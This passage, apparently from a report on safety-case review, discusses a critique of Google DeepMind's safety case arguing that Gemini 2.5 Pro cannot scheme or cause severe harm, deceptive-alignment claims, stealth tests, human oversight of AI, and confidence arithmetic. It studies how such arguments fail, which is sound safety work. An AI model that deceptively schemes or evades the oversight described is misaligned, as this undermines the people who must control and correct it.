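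DeepMind hadn't defined "severe harm", so the reviewers set a threshold of $1 billion in losses, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Knight Capital lost less than half of the $1 billion, so it isn't a counter-example by their definition. The CrowdStrike failure is, which makes the claim about employees false as written. DeepMind could reply that this was an accident and restrict the claim to deliberate harm. That would be reasonable, but the argument would then leave out accidents, although its top claim covers every kind of severe harm.

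The top claim in the diagram, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", is also stronger than the abstract's "almost certainly incapable" and broader than the text, which repeatedly limits the argument to scheming. The reviewers understood that DeepMind had made the claim broad on purpose, because it expected oversight to prevent severe harm whatever the model was trying to do. But if the conclusion depends on overseers, the argument is no longer purely about the model's inability. Some reviewers noticed this confusion on their first reading, though the team didn't develop the point.

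The table gives six of the claims and a challenge to each.

| Claim | Challenge | Who raised it first |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm requires basic situational awareness | The cited papers do not establish a minimum level | Reviewers |
| People under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm | DeepMind assumes that oversight works and gives no operational evidence | Reviewers |
| Oversight of AI will be at least as strong as oversight of people | Developers may have economic reasons to make it weaker | DeepMind |
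| The stealth tests reflect the ability needed in practice | The tests may be too hard or too specific | DeepMind |
| The model does worse than people on the stealth tests | Very few people took them, and their results were noisy | DeepMind |
| The model lacks sufficient situational awareness | The pass mark for the tests was arbitrary | Reviewers |

The review lists 20 challenges, ten of which DeepMind had already stated in its own paper. DeepMind had stated five of the eight challenges to its tests, but only five of the eleven to its theory of what a model would need to cause severe harm, which made the tests relevant. It had not stated the one challenge to the top claim. These numbers are small, but they fit the worry that authors find it hardest to question the assumptions they started from.

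DeepMind stated challenges to its own safety case but didn't resolve them. It maintained that the case would hold in the near future, but didn't estimate the remaining risks or explain why they were acceptable. An author following Hawkins's method would have had to answer the challenges before making that claim.

The reviewers also judged how strongly the test results supported each claim by asking whether the results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They concluded that the results were moderate evidence that the model performs poorly on these particular tests, but only weak evidence that it would lack the same abilities in real use. One reason is that nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness are variations on one task, so the reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. They thought only two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support.

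Several faults concerned the structure of the diagram. Terms such as "basic situational awareness" had no precise definition. The steps lacked side-claims to justify them, and evidence was attached directly to claims without an argument explaining its relevance. Feakins and colleagues also criticize another CAE safety case for attaching evidence directly to the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack.

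In the cyberattack example, attaching the test report directly to the claim of "no risk" wouldn't break any GSN rule, because evidence in GSN always attaches to a claim. The fault is that the step is too large. A test report can show that a model failed certain hacking exercises, but getting from there to "no risk" takes several more claims. A reviewer who knows only the drawing rules of one notation could miss this fault in the other.

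Finally, the team wrote three counter-cases, which are arguments that a safety case fails to justify its conclusion. The team argued that DeepMind relied too heavily on behavioural tests, that it relied too heavily on human oversight, and that it presented evidence only about the product. In aviation and nuclear power, regulators also expect evidence about the development process and the organisation. The team did not argue in any of the counter-cases that Gemini 2.5 Pro will cause severe harm.

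DeepMind played a small part in the review. One of its researchers, Mary Phuong, clarified the intended top claim before the project began, and the company was able to comment on a draft near the end. Barrett and colleagues describe their work as a first response, which a longer exchange could follow. Some of their findings may only mean that DeepMind hadn't published a document, since it could have a hazard analysis or a description of its oversight that outsiders haven't seen.

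It is also unclear what DeepMind used the safety case for. The company cited it in the documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it may have been mainly research. The reviewers held it to the standard for a deployment decision, and by that standard the gaps are serious. They add that the gaps reflect the current state of the field, and praise DeepMind for stating its argument more explicitly than most developers do.

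The review is stronger evidence that the safety case has faults than that the method helps reviewers find them. Team member Robin Bloomfield co-created Assurance 2.0, the approach the team used, and the team did not compare its results with those of reviewers who worked without it. The six members had already noted many of the faults as doubts on first reading, when they had just studied the method. More experienced members found more of them. Barrett and colleagues say that with closer contact they could have quickly rejected the safety case and asked for the missing information, as Kelly recommends when an argument fails an early step.

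### Questioning a GSN argument about a frontier model

Feakins and colleagues think AI developers have misunderstood what safety cases are for. They say developers too often test a finished model, find nothing seriously wrong and argue that it is therefore safe to deploy. An aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and test flights without a crash are only part of the argument for its safety. They present a GSN case study that follows a model throughout its life.

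The top claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact in its operational context. The strategy is to argue over identified hazardous events, and there are two sub-claims:

- "The risk of deceptive alignment is sufficiently controlled."
- "The capability of hazardous CBRN output is sufficiently controlled."

Deceptive alignment means that a model appears to share its developers' aims but has different ones. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Each sub-claim rests on three further claims: that there are sufficient controls during development, at deployment and after deployment.

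The first decomposition fails the sufficiency test. Suppose both sub-claims are true, but attackers use the model to plan a cyberattack that wrecks a region's power stations. The case study's definition of catastrophe includes large-scale, irreversible physical damage from malicious use, so the top claim would be false. The decomposition needs either a sub-claim about cyberattacks or a reason to think the model couldn't contribute to such an attack.

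The context attached to the strategy makes this harder to settle because it is a list of hazardous events that includes the two above and ends with "etc". Nobody can check that every item on an unfinished list has a sub-claim. The diagram also has a marker for a confidence argument that the hazards are complete and relevant. That is a sensible place for the completeness premise, but no confidence argument can show that the list is complete until the author replaces "etc" with actual hazards.

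The sub-claim about CBRN output also depends on the one about deceptive alignment, although the diagram shows them as separate lines of support. Much of the evidence about CBRN output would come from testing how the model responds to requests for dangerous information. If the model were deceptively aligned, its behaviour in tests would be a less reliable guide to its behaviour afterwards. An author could add a side argument on why the CBRN tests would still be informative.

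Lower down, the evidence for controls during development includes an "X%" increase in how faithfully the model's written reasoning reflects the way it reaches its answers, with X left for the author to fill in. Even a large increase may not be *sufficient*, which is what the claim above it requires. If the reasoning was faithful in 20% of cases and is now faithful in 30%, it has improved by half but is still unfaithful in most cases. The author needs to state what level would be enough and explain why. Another supporting claim is that studying the model's internal workings has increased the developers' understanding of its situational awareness, which may help them design a control but isn't itself a control.

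The division into stages may also leave a gap, because companies often use a new model internally before they release it, and an author could easily treat this period as neither development nor deployment. DeepMind's safety case was about internal deployment, and the House of Commons committee lists insufficient controls on such deployment among the ten gaps.

Feakins and colleagues chose two hazardous events out of many to illustrate the structure, and they want such diagrams to help authors find what is missing, so it would be unfair to treat the case study as a failed safety case. But a company that copied the diagram and filled in the blanks would have the same gaps in its own safety case.

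### Arguments that cover the whole system

Habli, Hawkins and five colleagues proposed a broader structure in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025). BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced case considers safety alongside other ethical questions, such as privacy and fairness. An integrated case connects the social and technical parts of the argument, and a grounded one follows established safety practice.

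The York researchers divide the safety case into layers. The top layer is an ethical argument about whether using the system is acceptable at all, given who benefits and who bears the risks. The layer below is an argument that the whole system is safe in the setting where people will use it. A further layer covers the AI model inside the system, with different arguments for single-purpose and general-purpose models.

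This division helps locate the main weakness in DeepMind's case. Barrett and colleagues made their own model of the deployed system. Its eleven components include the language model, the software that gives it instructions, its memory, its tools, the monitors and the people who review its work. DeepMind's tests covered only the language model. In York's terms, DeepMind had evidence for the lowest layer and drew a conclusion about the layer above. To justify that conclusion, it would also have needed claims about the other ten components and how they interact.

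Aurora, an American developer of driverless lorries, has published a GSN framework that includes claims about both the vehicle and the company. Its top claim is that the company's self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. There are five sub-claims:

| Aurora's label | Sub-claim, in brief |
|---|---|
| Proficient | The vehicle is acceptably safe in normal operation |
| Fail-safe | It is acceptably safe when faults and failures occur |
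| Continuously improving | The company evaluates and resolves potential safety issues |
| Resilient | The vehicle is acceptably safe under foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events |
| Trustworthy | The company itself is trustworthy |

The claims about improvement and trustworthiness supply the kind of evidence that Barrett and colleagues found missing from DeepMind's case. Aurora's split into normal operation, faults and unavoidable events may miss combinations of the three. Each branch may have a sound argument, but a sensor could fail just as another driver swerves into the lorry's lane, and an author who developed the branches separately might never consider both at once. The argument about European airspace had a similar gap at the borders between regions.

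Public roads are an open environment, as Diskin and colleagues pointed out, but a lorry company can limit the conditions its vehicles drive in by choosing the routes, keeping the vehicles off the road in bad weather and setting a maximum speed. The safety case then has to cover only those conditions, provided the company can show that the vehicles stay within them.

### Whether anyone can list a general-purpose model's hazards

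A general-purpose model is harder to restrict, and this is the basis of a serious objection to arguing hazard by hazard. With H(s, e) for the credible hazards of system s in environment e, and L for the hazard log, the completeness premise becomes

H(s, e) ⊆ L

for every combination of system and environment that the top claim covers. For the insulin pump there is essentially one combination, and the difficulty is finding all its hazards. With a general-purpose model, s changes whenever a customer connects a new tool, and e changes whenever somebody finds a new use. A hazard log that was complete on Monday could be incomplete by Friday, although the developer hadn't altered the model.

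The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case couldn't tell whether its claim concerned the language model alone or also its memory, tools and safeguards. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom maintain software that billions of people use. DeepMind extended the case to the model's immediate successors within four months, but set no measurable condition for when it would stop applying. The argument relied on the model lacking certain abilities, yet DeepMind's engineers would have been trying to improve some of them during those months, because a model that understands its situation is more useful.

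It isn't clear which events belong on the list of hazardous events. Feakins and colleagues discuss goal misspecification, where developers train a model towards a goal that differs from what they want. They ask whether this counts as a hazardous event only when it could cause billions of dollars of damage, when deaths are foreseeable, or when the model is also superintelligent. They also ask who should decide.

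They also raise a problem with risk assessment. Engineers usually measure a risk by combining the probability of a harm with its severity, and the severity of human extinction might seem infinite. Feakins and colleagues suggest that the ALARP principle eases this difficulty. It is hard to see how it could. ALARP depends on comparing cost with benefit, and the benefit of lowering a probability by Δp is roughly

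Δp × severity.

If the severity is infinite, any reduction in risk has infinite benefit, and no cost could be disproportionate. The developer would need either a finite figure for the harm or a maximum probability that society is willing to accept.

Safety engineers have a good reply to the rest of the objection. A safety case has never been about a system in every possible use, only in a deployment that the author chooses and states in the context. Barrett and colleagues recommend, for instance, that DeepMind limit its claim about oversight to an environment with specified oversight mechanisms, so that the safety case wouldn't apply where those mechanisms were absent. In the notation above, the author reduces the number of combinations of s and e until the engineers can search each one for hazards.

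An analyst can also draw the boundary of a system without understanding everything inside it. Barrett and colleagues couldn't explain how Gemini 2.5 Pro reaches its decisions, but they could list the components around it and say which ones create, restrict or detect its actions. A reviewer can then ask what would happen if each component failed.

The hazard list doesn't have to be final either. Feakins and colleagues stress that engineers in other industries keep assessing hazards until a system goes out of service. For AI, Barrett and colleagues suggest stating in advance what would trigger a new assessment, such as an updated model, a jump in measured ability or a wider deployment. Reports of near misses would go into the hazard log. With these arrangements, the first version of the log can omit some hazards, but not those that could cause a catastrophe before anyone had time to react.

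An inability argument like DeepMind's also has a completeness premise, that every severe harm requires a particular ability. If the model lacks that ability, the author doesn't have to name the harms, but someone still has to search for hazards, if only to test the premise. A single harm that doesn't require the ability defeats the argument, and the reviewers found their counter-example by looking at how severe harm had actually happened.

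The engineers' reply is convincing for a hospital's note-taking program, and fairly convincing for a model that a company uses internally with fixed permissions. It is weaker for a model offered through a public API, one of the operational contexts Feakins and colleagues suggest, because thousands of customers then decide what the system is and where it operates. The developer can restrict some uses and monitor others, but each restriction makes a general-purpose product less valuable, so there will be commercial pressure to keep the operational context broad.

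The reply mostly fails for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that such models are difficult to control once released. The developer can't see how people are using them, enforce the conditions in the safety case or withdraw every copy when a new hazard appears. A safety case for an open-weight model would therefore have to cover almost any use from the day of release, including use by people who have deliberately removed its safeguards.

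## What thorough review costs in labour and where to spend it

Reviewing a safety case thoroughly takes many hours from people who understand both the system and the ways safety arguments go wrong, and such people are scarce. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists a shortage of experienced staff among the main challenges its participants faced, along with a lack of software tools and poor integration with the rest of development. An organisation therefore has to decide how many hours to spend on review and which parts of the argument need them most.

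### Published figures on size and effort

Researchers have published few figures for the time a safety case takes, but they do repeat that the safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) takes these figures from a 2019 survey by Maksimov and colleagues. The figures seem to be older than that, since papers on safety case tools cite them from earlier work.

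This figure measures size, but an example in Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025), *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, allows a rough estimate of hours. Their program warns when somebody approves a document suspiciously fast, and it flagged a 29-page report that an engineer had approved in 2 hours and 52 minutes, or about six minutes a page. Even at that pace, reading 500 pages once would take about 50 hours, and reading 400 supporting documents of 29 pages each would take another 1,150 hours. Few projects could pay for that, so a reviewer of such a case will probably read only a sample of the documents.

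The figures for building a case are a little better. Three engineers and a doctoral student took about three months to build an assurance case for the machine protection system of the Large Hadron Collider. The case has 506 elements, which is medium-sized by industrial standards. Even if all four people worked on it full time, the total is about twelve person-months, or slightly under four hours per element.

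The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months, according to the published total, which covers review alone. That is roughly 600 hours, or 30 hours for each of the 20 challenges the reviewers listed. The reviewers spent some of that time learning about safety cases, so a regulator's experienced staff might need less.

Regulators could collect better figures. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) surveyed compliance costs as part of its evaluation of the offshore safety case regulations, although these cover much more than review.

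### How the labour grows with each level

In a simple model of how quickly the work grows, every claim splits into four, the argument has four levels of decomposition, and questioning one decomposition takes four person-hours. These numbers are assumptions and don't come from a real project.

| Level | Decompositions | Person-hours | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 20 |
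| 3 | 16 | 64 | 84 |
| 4 | 64 | 256 | 340 |

In general, if each claim splits into b parts over L levels, the number of decompositions is

1 + b + b² + … + bᴸ⁻¹ = (bᴸ − 1) ÷ (b − 1).

The bottom level accounts for three quarters of the 340 hours. A fifth level would raise the total to 1,364 hours. If each claim split into three instead of four, the original four levels would take only 160 hours. The total therefore depends heavily on the shape of the argument, but the top two levels are a small part of the work in each version. In the original version, they take 20 hours, about 6% of the total.

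Now assume that each decomposition has a 2% chance of containing a serious flaw, independently of the others. The chance that the argument contains at least one is

1 − 0.98⁸⁵ ≈ 82%.

Suppose a full review catches 60% of these flaws and the engineers correct them without creating new ones. The chance of a flaw in each decomposition falls to 0.8%, and the chance that at least one remains is

1 − 0.992⁸⁵ ≈ 49%.

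So after 340 hours, the argument would still have a roughly even chance of containing a serious flaw. The assumed 60% catch rate may also be too high. Greenwell and Knight's team reviewed arguments that contained, by a rough estimate, 58 faults. The better of the two reviewers found about 41% of them, and the pair together found 53%. With a 40% catch rate, the modelled chance that a serious flaw remains would be 64%.

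In this model, reviewing only the top two levels lowers the chance of a flaw only from 82% to 81%, because 80 of the 85 decompositions go unexamined. However, the model assumes that flaws are equally likely in every decomposition and equally harmful. A flaw near the top can undermine everything below it, and flaws may also be more likely there. For instance, DeepMind had anticipated a smaller share of the challenges to its theory of how severe harm happens than of the challenges to its tests. If each of the top five decompositions had a 20% chance of a serious flaw, reviewers would find ten times as many flaws per hour there as lower down.

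The assumption of independence ignores shared causes of error. An author who misunderstands the system may repeat the same mistake throughout the argument, as with the bad inference that appeared 15 times in the argument about the vertical distance between aircraft. In the extreme case, either all 85 decompositions would be flawed or none would. At the same 2% rate, the chance of at least one flaw would then be only 2%, but if it occurred, the whole argument would fail.

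Two reviewers can also miss flaws for the same reason. In the model, adding a second independent reviewer who also caught 60% of the flaws would lower the chance that a flaw remains from 49% to 24%, and would take another 340 hours. But if both reviewers are software engineers who have never treated a patient, they will probably overlook the same clinical problems. A doctor might be a better second reviewer than another engineer, even if the doctor found fewer flaws overall.

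### How confidence falls as the argument grows

A developer also has to decide when to stop reviewing. One approach is to assign a probability to the top claim and keep reviewing until that probability is high enough. At 95%, the developer's confidence would be like that of a weather forecaster whose predictions come true 19 times out of 20.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried this on part of a published template for arguing that an AI system poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. They examined the claim that the developer would detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. This claim has three sub-claims: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff update the safety case within five more days, and the developer takes the system offline within one day after that.

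They assigned a confidence to seven components, with made-up values to illustrate the method:

| Sub-claim or inference | Confidence that the evidence shows it | Confidence in the side-claim |
|---|---|---|
| Detection within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Safety case updated within five days | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| System offline within one day | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| The three sub-claims together establish the main claim | – | 0.8 |

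The first three side-claims concern where the evidence came from. The **product method** multiplies all seven values:

0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.17.

The **sum of doubts** method subtracts each value from 1 to get a doubt, adds up the doubts, and subtracts the total from 1:

1 − (0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.2) = −0.5.

A probability can't be negative, so this counts as zero. The method gives a lower limit, and here the limit is uninformative.

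Barrett and colleagues then asked how high the seven values would need to be for an overall confidence of 95%, if all seven were equal. By the product method,

p⁷ = 0.95, so p = 0.95^(1/7) ≈ 0.9927.

By the sum of doubts,

1 − 7(1 − p) = 0.95, so p = 1 − 0.05 ÷ 7 ≈ 0.9929.

Both methods require about 99.3% confidence in each component. They agree closely because the doubts are now so small that their products are negligible. An argument with 85 decompositions would require about 99.94% confidence in each doubtful component, even if each decomposition had only one.

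Only the product method needs the components to be independent, though Barrett and colleagues write that both methods assume this. The chance that at least one of several statements is false is never greater than the sum of their separate chances of being false, however they are related. Adding up the doubts therefore still gives a valid lower limit on confidence when, say, the same overworked team is responsible for detection and shutdown.

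The most serious objection to these calculations is that experts would have to guess the inputs. A confidence of 99.3% means being wrong about once in 140 similar judgements, and nobody has a record of 140 similar judgements about attacks of a kind that hasn't happened yet. Small differences between guesses would matter. If each value were 98% instead of 99.3%, the product would fall from 95% to 87%.

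The methods also penalise thoroughness. Adding a step that the argument needs lowers the overall figure even if the author is 99% confident in that step, and deleting it would raise the figure without making the system safer. Bloomfield and Rushby allow assessors to adjust the result to credit smaller, better-justified steps, but Barrett and colleagues point out that such adjustments are subjective and make assessments harder to compare.

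Both methods also treat every component as necessary, even when it isn't. Suppose two independent safety devices each have a 90% chance of preventing an accident, and either one is enough. The chance that at least one works is 99%, but an assessor who multiplied the two values would get 81%. More elaborate methods can represent alternatives and dependence, but they need even more numbers from the experts.

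Barrett and colleagues conclude, as Bloomfield and Rushby had, that such figures are more useful for comparisons than as absolute values. An assessor could use them to find which doubt lowers the result most, or to estimate how much a new test would help. They can't reliably show when to stop reviewing, although that was one reason for wanting them.

### Which challenges to investigate first

Hawkins's advice to leave out trivial challenges saves labour immediately, but Hawkins gives no threshold for what counts as trivial. Other guidance isn't much more definite. The CAA, Britain's civil aviation regulator, tells assessors of safety cases for changes to vary the rigour of their work and the size of their samples with the risk. It outlines methods but doesn't formally define them, because how to do this is "not yet sufficiently understood". In August 2021 the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group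 was still preparing its guidance on proportionality.

Barrett and colleagues propose a more explicit procedure. Reviewers begin with challenges to the reasoning, and then take those that would force the largest changes to the argument or the system if they succeeded. They rank the remaining challenges by a score:

score = (w₁ × probability + w₂ × impact) ÷ (w₃ × effort).

The probability is how likely the challenge is to succeed. The impact is how much confidence in the top claim would rise if someone refuted the challenge. The effort is a relative estimate between 0 and 1. The reviewers choose the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ in advance.

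One challenge in their example is that ordinary cyberattacks have gone undetected for weeks, which casts doubt on the claim about detection within a day. This challenge has a probability of 0.75, an impact of 0.08 and an effort of 0.6. The other challenge is that managers under pressure to keep the system online may ignore the shutdown procedure. It has a probability of 0.65, an impact of 0.03 and an effort of 0.8. With all weights set to 1, the first challenge scores 1.38 and the second 0.85, so the reviewers would investigate detection first.

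The formula adds probability and impact, so a challenge can score highly while having no impact. A known misprint in a test report has a probability of 1, an impact of 0 and an effort of perhaps 0.1, so it scores 10, far above either of the serious challenges in the example. Barrett and colleagues recommend testing how sensitive the ranking is to the weights, but multiplying the probability by a measure of potential harm would be more sensible. The formula also assumes that challenges are independent, although a single test might settle several of them.

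Ranking challenges saves less labour than ignoring some of them would, because Assurance 2.0 requires the authors to resolve every challenge eventually. The order matters when an early answer changes the later work. If reviewers first discover that the detection system doesn't work, the developer may redesign it, and then nobody needs to answer questions about the old design.

### Looking for fragile branches

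Reviewers can also use sensitivity analysis to concentrate on the parts of the argument where a small change in confidence has a large effect on the top claim. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a claim that an algorithm is correct, supported by tests and a formal proof. The team is 90% confident in the test results, but rates the strength of their support for the claim at only 17% because testing can't cover every case. The proof would establish the claim completely if it were correct, but the team is only 50% confident in it because no expert has checked it.

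If either kind of support can establish the claim, and nothing else does, the confidence is

1 − (1 − 0.9 × 0.17) × (1 − 0.5 × 1) ≈ 58%.

Complete confidence in the test results would raise the total by less than one percentage point. If an expert checked the proof and confidence in it rose to 90%, the total would rise to about 92%. Having an expert check the proof is clearly the better use of effort, even if the estimates are somewhat wrong.

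Ordinary sensitivity analysis follows the branches of the diagram, so it misses causes that branches share. Hobbs and colleagues became interested in this problem after engineers found that a piece of test equipment had been out of calibration. The safety case was already in use, and the discovery cast doubt on tests in many parts of the argument, wherever the equipment had been used. The researchers therefore added details to each item of evidence, such as who produced and approved it, when, and with what equipment.

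Hobbs and colleagues tried this on an example safety case for a train control system, with 58 claims, 5 strategies and 42 items of evidence. The engineer who approved the 29-page report so quickly had also approved almost all the other verification reports. When they used the program to cast doubt on all her approvals, confidence in the top claim fell by 67.68%. The two decimal places are spurious precision, which they warn about elsewhere in the paper. The finding is still useful, because a project manager could ask a colleague to check some of her reports before anything went wrong.

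Typing in these details by hand was tedious. A real project team could take most of them from the software that stores its documents, but would still have to choose what to record, and Hobbs and colleagues admit that the list of possible shared factors is almost endless. This kind of analysis also can't find a missing hazard. The pump's argument had no box for the battery that might burn a patient, so there was no confidence value to change.

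### Patterns and modules

Reusing part of an argument can save both the author and the reviewer from starting again. Suppose the bottom 64 decompositions in the model with 85 all follow one pattern. Reviewers might spend 20 hours on the pattern and one hour on the details of each use. With the usual four hours for each of the other 21, the total would be 168 hours instead of 340.

*Tool support for assurance case development* (Denney, 2022) describes AdvoCATE, a NASA program that creates arguments from patterns automatically and can show them at several levels of detail. Denney's group has used it on projects involving unmanned aircraft. A reviewer still has to check a pattern's assumptions each time, because filling in the pattern faster doesn't show that it suits the system.

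A mistake in a pattern also spreads to every argument that uses it. In the model, one bad pattern would put the same flaw in 64 places, and reviewers who trusted the pattern would spend an hour on each without questioning it. Such a mistake can last for years, as the misplaced assumption in the GSN standard's introductory example did. If a project has to cut review hours, it should therefore cut the 20 hours on the pattern itself last.

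Modules divide a large argument into parts with defined boundaries, such as one for each component or supplier. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group recommends them to make large arguments easier to understand and to manage the effects of change. Several teams can review modules at the same time, which shortens the schedule but doesn't reduce the total hours. Labour falls only when a project can reuse a module or leave it unchanged when something outside it changes.

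The main risk with modules is at their boundaries. The working group requires authors to manage the relationships between modules and keep them consistent, which adds work. For example, two teams might separately approve an insulin pump's dosing and alarm modules without noticing that both depend on the same battery. The review budget needs to include time to check how the modules fit together as well as time to check each module.

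### Reviewing again after a change

Much of the labour comes after the first approval. *ACCESS* (2024) points out that evaluating a safety case usually requires tracing and checking the engineering documents behind it, and that a change to one of these documents can force a new evaluation. Borg, de la Vara and Wnuk (2016) estimated from 14 interviews in Sweden and India that engineers on one automation system spent an average of 50 to 100 hours a year analysing the effects of changes, though the amount varied considerably with the project phase. *Survey on Safety Evidence Change Impact Analysis in Practice*, which received 97 valid responses from 28 countries, found little automation in this work. Respondents complained most often about insufficient tool support.

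Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, explain how a GSN diagram can limit the review to what a change affects. The engineer marks the changed element and follows the lines to find what depends on it. A change to evidence affects the claims above it. A change to a context also affects everything beneath the claim or strategy it belongs to. The engineer then chooses a repair and checks whether it damages anything else.

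The difference in labour can be large. The table applies these rules to the model with 85 decompositions.

| What changes | Decompositions to question again | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|
| One item of evidence at the bottom | 4 | 16 |
| The context of one of the four claims below the top | 22 | 88 |
| The context of the top claim | 85 | 340 |

These are the *possible* effects, and the engineer may be able to stop sooner. In Kelly and McDermid's example, a nuclear reactor's shutdown system has to respond in less than five seconds. An analysis of the software gave a worst-case time of 2.7 seconds, and the longest time in tests was 2.4 seconds. Engineers later discovered a flaw in the analysis tool, but the tests still supported the response-time claim with a margin of 2.6 seconds. The engineers could accept a weaker argument for a while or repeat the analysis with a corrected tool. Kelly and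 McDermid think repeating the analysis is probably the best choice.

Kelly and McDermid recommend building in such margins and using different kinds of evidence, so that a change does less damage. But an ordinary GSN diagram doesn't show whether each item of evidence is sufficient alone or only with the others. The author has to state this, or a later engineer may wrongly assume that the tests alone are enough. Several small changes can also together use up a margin that none of them would use up alone, so the engineer should compare the current margin with the original one.

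This kind of selective review depends on someone noticing the change. Kelly and McDermid describe train drivers who hear a warning so often that they cancel it automatically. The assumption that drivers respond to the warning is then no longer true, but a reviewer who waits for a revised document will miss this because the equipment and documents have stayed the same.

The diagram also leaves out some connections between items of evidence. For example, engineers may use a study of component failures to calculate the probabilities in a fault tree. If the study changes, the fault tree may change too, but no line in the diagram joins them. Kelly and McDermid tell engineers to trace these connections before they use the diagram.

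They also recommend recording each decision that a change doesn't affect some part of the argument, along with the reason. This takes a few minutes and is worth doing because a wrong decision removes part of the safety case from review. They found software vital for following the effects of a change through any non-trivial argument. It can't decide which effects are real, so the engineer still has to judge each one.

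### Whether early questioning saves more than it costs

Early questioning makes design changes cheaper and can also save the author work. An author who discovers at once that the strategy at the top of the argument is wrong has only one decomposition to rewrite, whereas discovering it at the end may mean rewriting many of the 84 below it as well.

Under the model's assumptions, a full review takes 340 hours and finds about one serious flaw (85 × 0.02 × 0.6 = 1.02). Early questioning would therefore save labour overall if finding a flaw early avoided more than roughly 333 hours of later work, or two months for one engineer. Redesigning a medical pump and repeating its tests could easily take longer than that. If the project would have done the same review later anyway, the threshold is much lower, because the only extra work is re-questioning whatever changes in the meantime. A flaw that could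 injure patients would be worth finding even if doing so saved no labour.

The best practical evidence that questioning finds faults comes from BlackBerry QNX, which makes an operating system for safety-critical products. *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (Hobbs, 2019) describes how the company changed its method. For six rounds of certification between 2010 and 2016, it prepared two versions of each assurance case, one in GSN for the auditors and one using a probability model to convince its own safety engineers. In 2018 it used a single GSN argument and asked the engineers to record every reason they could think of to doubt it.

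They found more than twenty problems that the earlier cases and audits had missed. One concerned a rule that programmers must publish the results of an automatic check whenever they submit code for review. Whenever the safety engineers had asked whether people followed the rule, the answer was yes. When they asked instead whether anyone could think of a time when people hadn't, some programmers said that colleagues didn't always publish new results when they resubmitted revised code. The programmers had been uneasy about this for some time but hadn't thought it serious enough to report.

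The company fixed some of the problems immediately. Others needed slower changes, and it had to submit thirteen requests to its certification body, each admitting a departure from the safety standard and giving a plan to correct it. Hobbs says that preparing one case instead of two was "a significant reduction in work", but gives no hours. That saving came from dropping the duplicate argument, so it doesn't show what the company gained by finding faults sooner. This is also the company's account of its own work. The engineers had six earlier cases to build on, so they might have found some of the problems on a seventh attempt even with the old method.

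Hobbs and colleagues also mention a project in which writing the safety case early saved work. A single project can't show how large the saving usually is or how often early work is wasted because the design changes. Habli and colleagues include efficiency among the things that research on safety cases still needs to establish, and nobody seems to have published a comparison of the total labour on similar projects with early and late questioning.

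A company could begin to measure this using records it already partly keeps. For each serious flaw, it would note when someone found it, how many hours of review that took and how many hours it took to correct. After several projects, it could compare the hours spent correcting flaws found during design with those spent correcting flaws found in the final review. The comparison would have to account for the possibility that flaws which survive until the final review are harder to correct at any stage.

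## Using language models to find weaknesses in the argument

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to generate text. It can list objections to a safety argument in minutes, whereas a thorough review by people takes weeks or months. Several research groups have therefore tested whether language models can do some of the questioning.

### From a diagram to a list of challenges

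Yu and colleagues had language models review GSN arguments using the four minimum steps of Kelly's review process. Their procedure, with the sorting that a real project would need at the end, has five stages:

1. Somebody converts the diagram into structured text that gives each element's label, type and wording, and the links between elements.
2. The researchers write a prompt (the instructions for the model) that includes the meaning of each GSN element and line.
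3. They add one review criterion, such as whether the premises are strong enough to support the conclusion, and the order in which to work.
4. The model lists each issue with the label of the element concerned, a description and a suggested repair. For Kelly's fourth step, it also lists challenges and the element each would defeat.
5. A person decides which of the issues and challenges are real.

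As text, the start of the infusion pump's argument might look like this:

- G1: The infusion pump is adequately safe for routine use.
- S1 (supports G1): Argue over each identified credible hazard.
- C1 (context of S1): The hazard log.
- G2, G3 and G4 (support S1): The risk from hypoglycaemia, hyperglycaemia and infection is as low as reasonably practicable.

A good answer from the model would name S1 and object that nothing here shows that the hazard log is complete. Saying that G2 needs evidence would be a poor answer, because that is true of any claim the author hasn't developed yet.

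The first stage needs more care than it seems to. Yu and colleagues had to convert three of their five diagrams by hand. If whoever converts a diagram attaches an assumption to the wrong element, the model will review a different argument from the one in the diagram.

### How four models reviewed published arguments

Yu and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. They took five arguments from published papers, each with 24 to 76 elements. Three concern cars, one a pump that lets patients control their own pain relief, and one the security of an instant messaging server. The models reviewed four of the arguments, and the fifth served as a worked example in some prompts.

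Each prompt had three versions, one with the criterion alone, one with step-by-step instructions, and one with the instructions and the worked example. The researchers ran every prompt five times on each model, producing 960 reviews. Two of the researchers agreed on rating guidelines, and one of the two then rated every review from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on three qualities. Informativeness is how concretely a review describes the issues, coherence is how free it is of false or nonsensical statements, and usefulness is how much it would help the argument's author.

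The table gives the average ratings for Kelly's fourth step, in which the reviewer criticises the reasoning itself. The prompts for these reviews included the instructions and the example.

| Model | Informativeness | Coherence | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.1 | 2.15 | 3.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 3.15 |
| GPT-4o | 1.3 | 2.7 | 3.35 |
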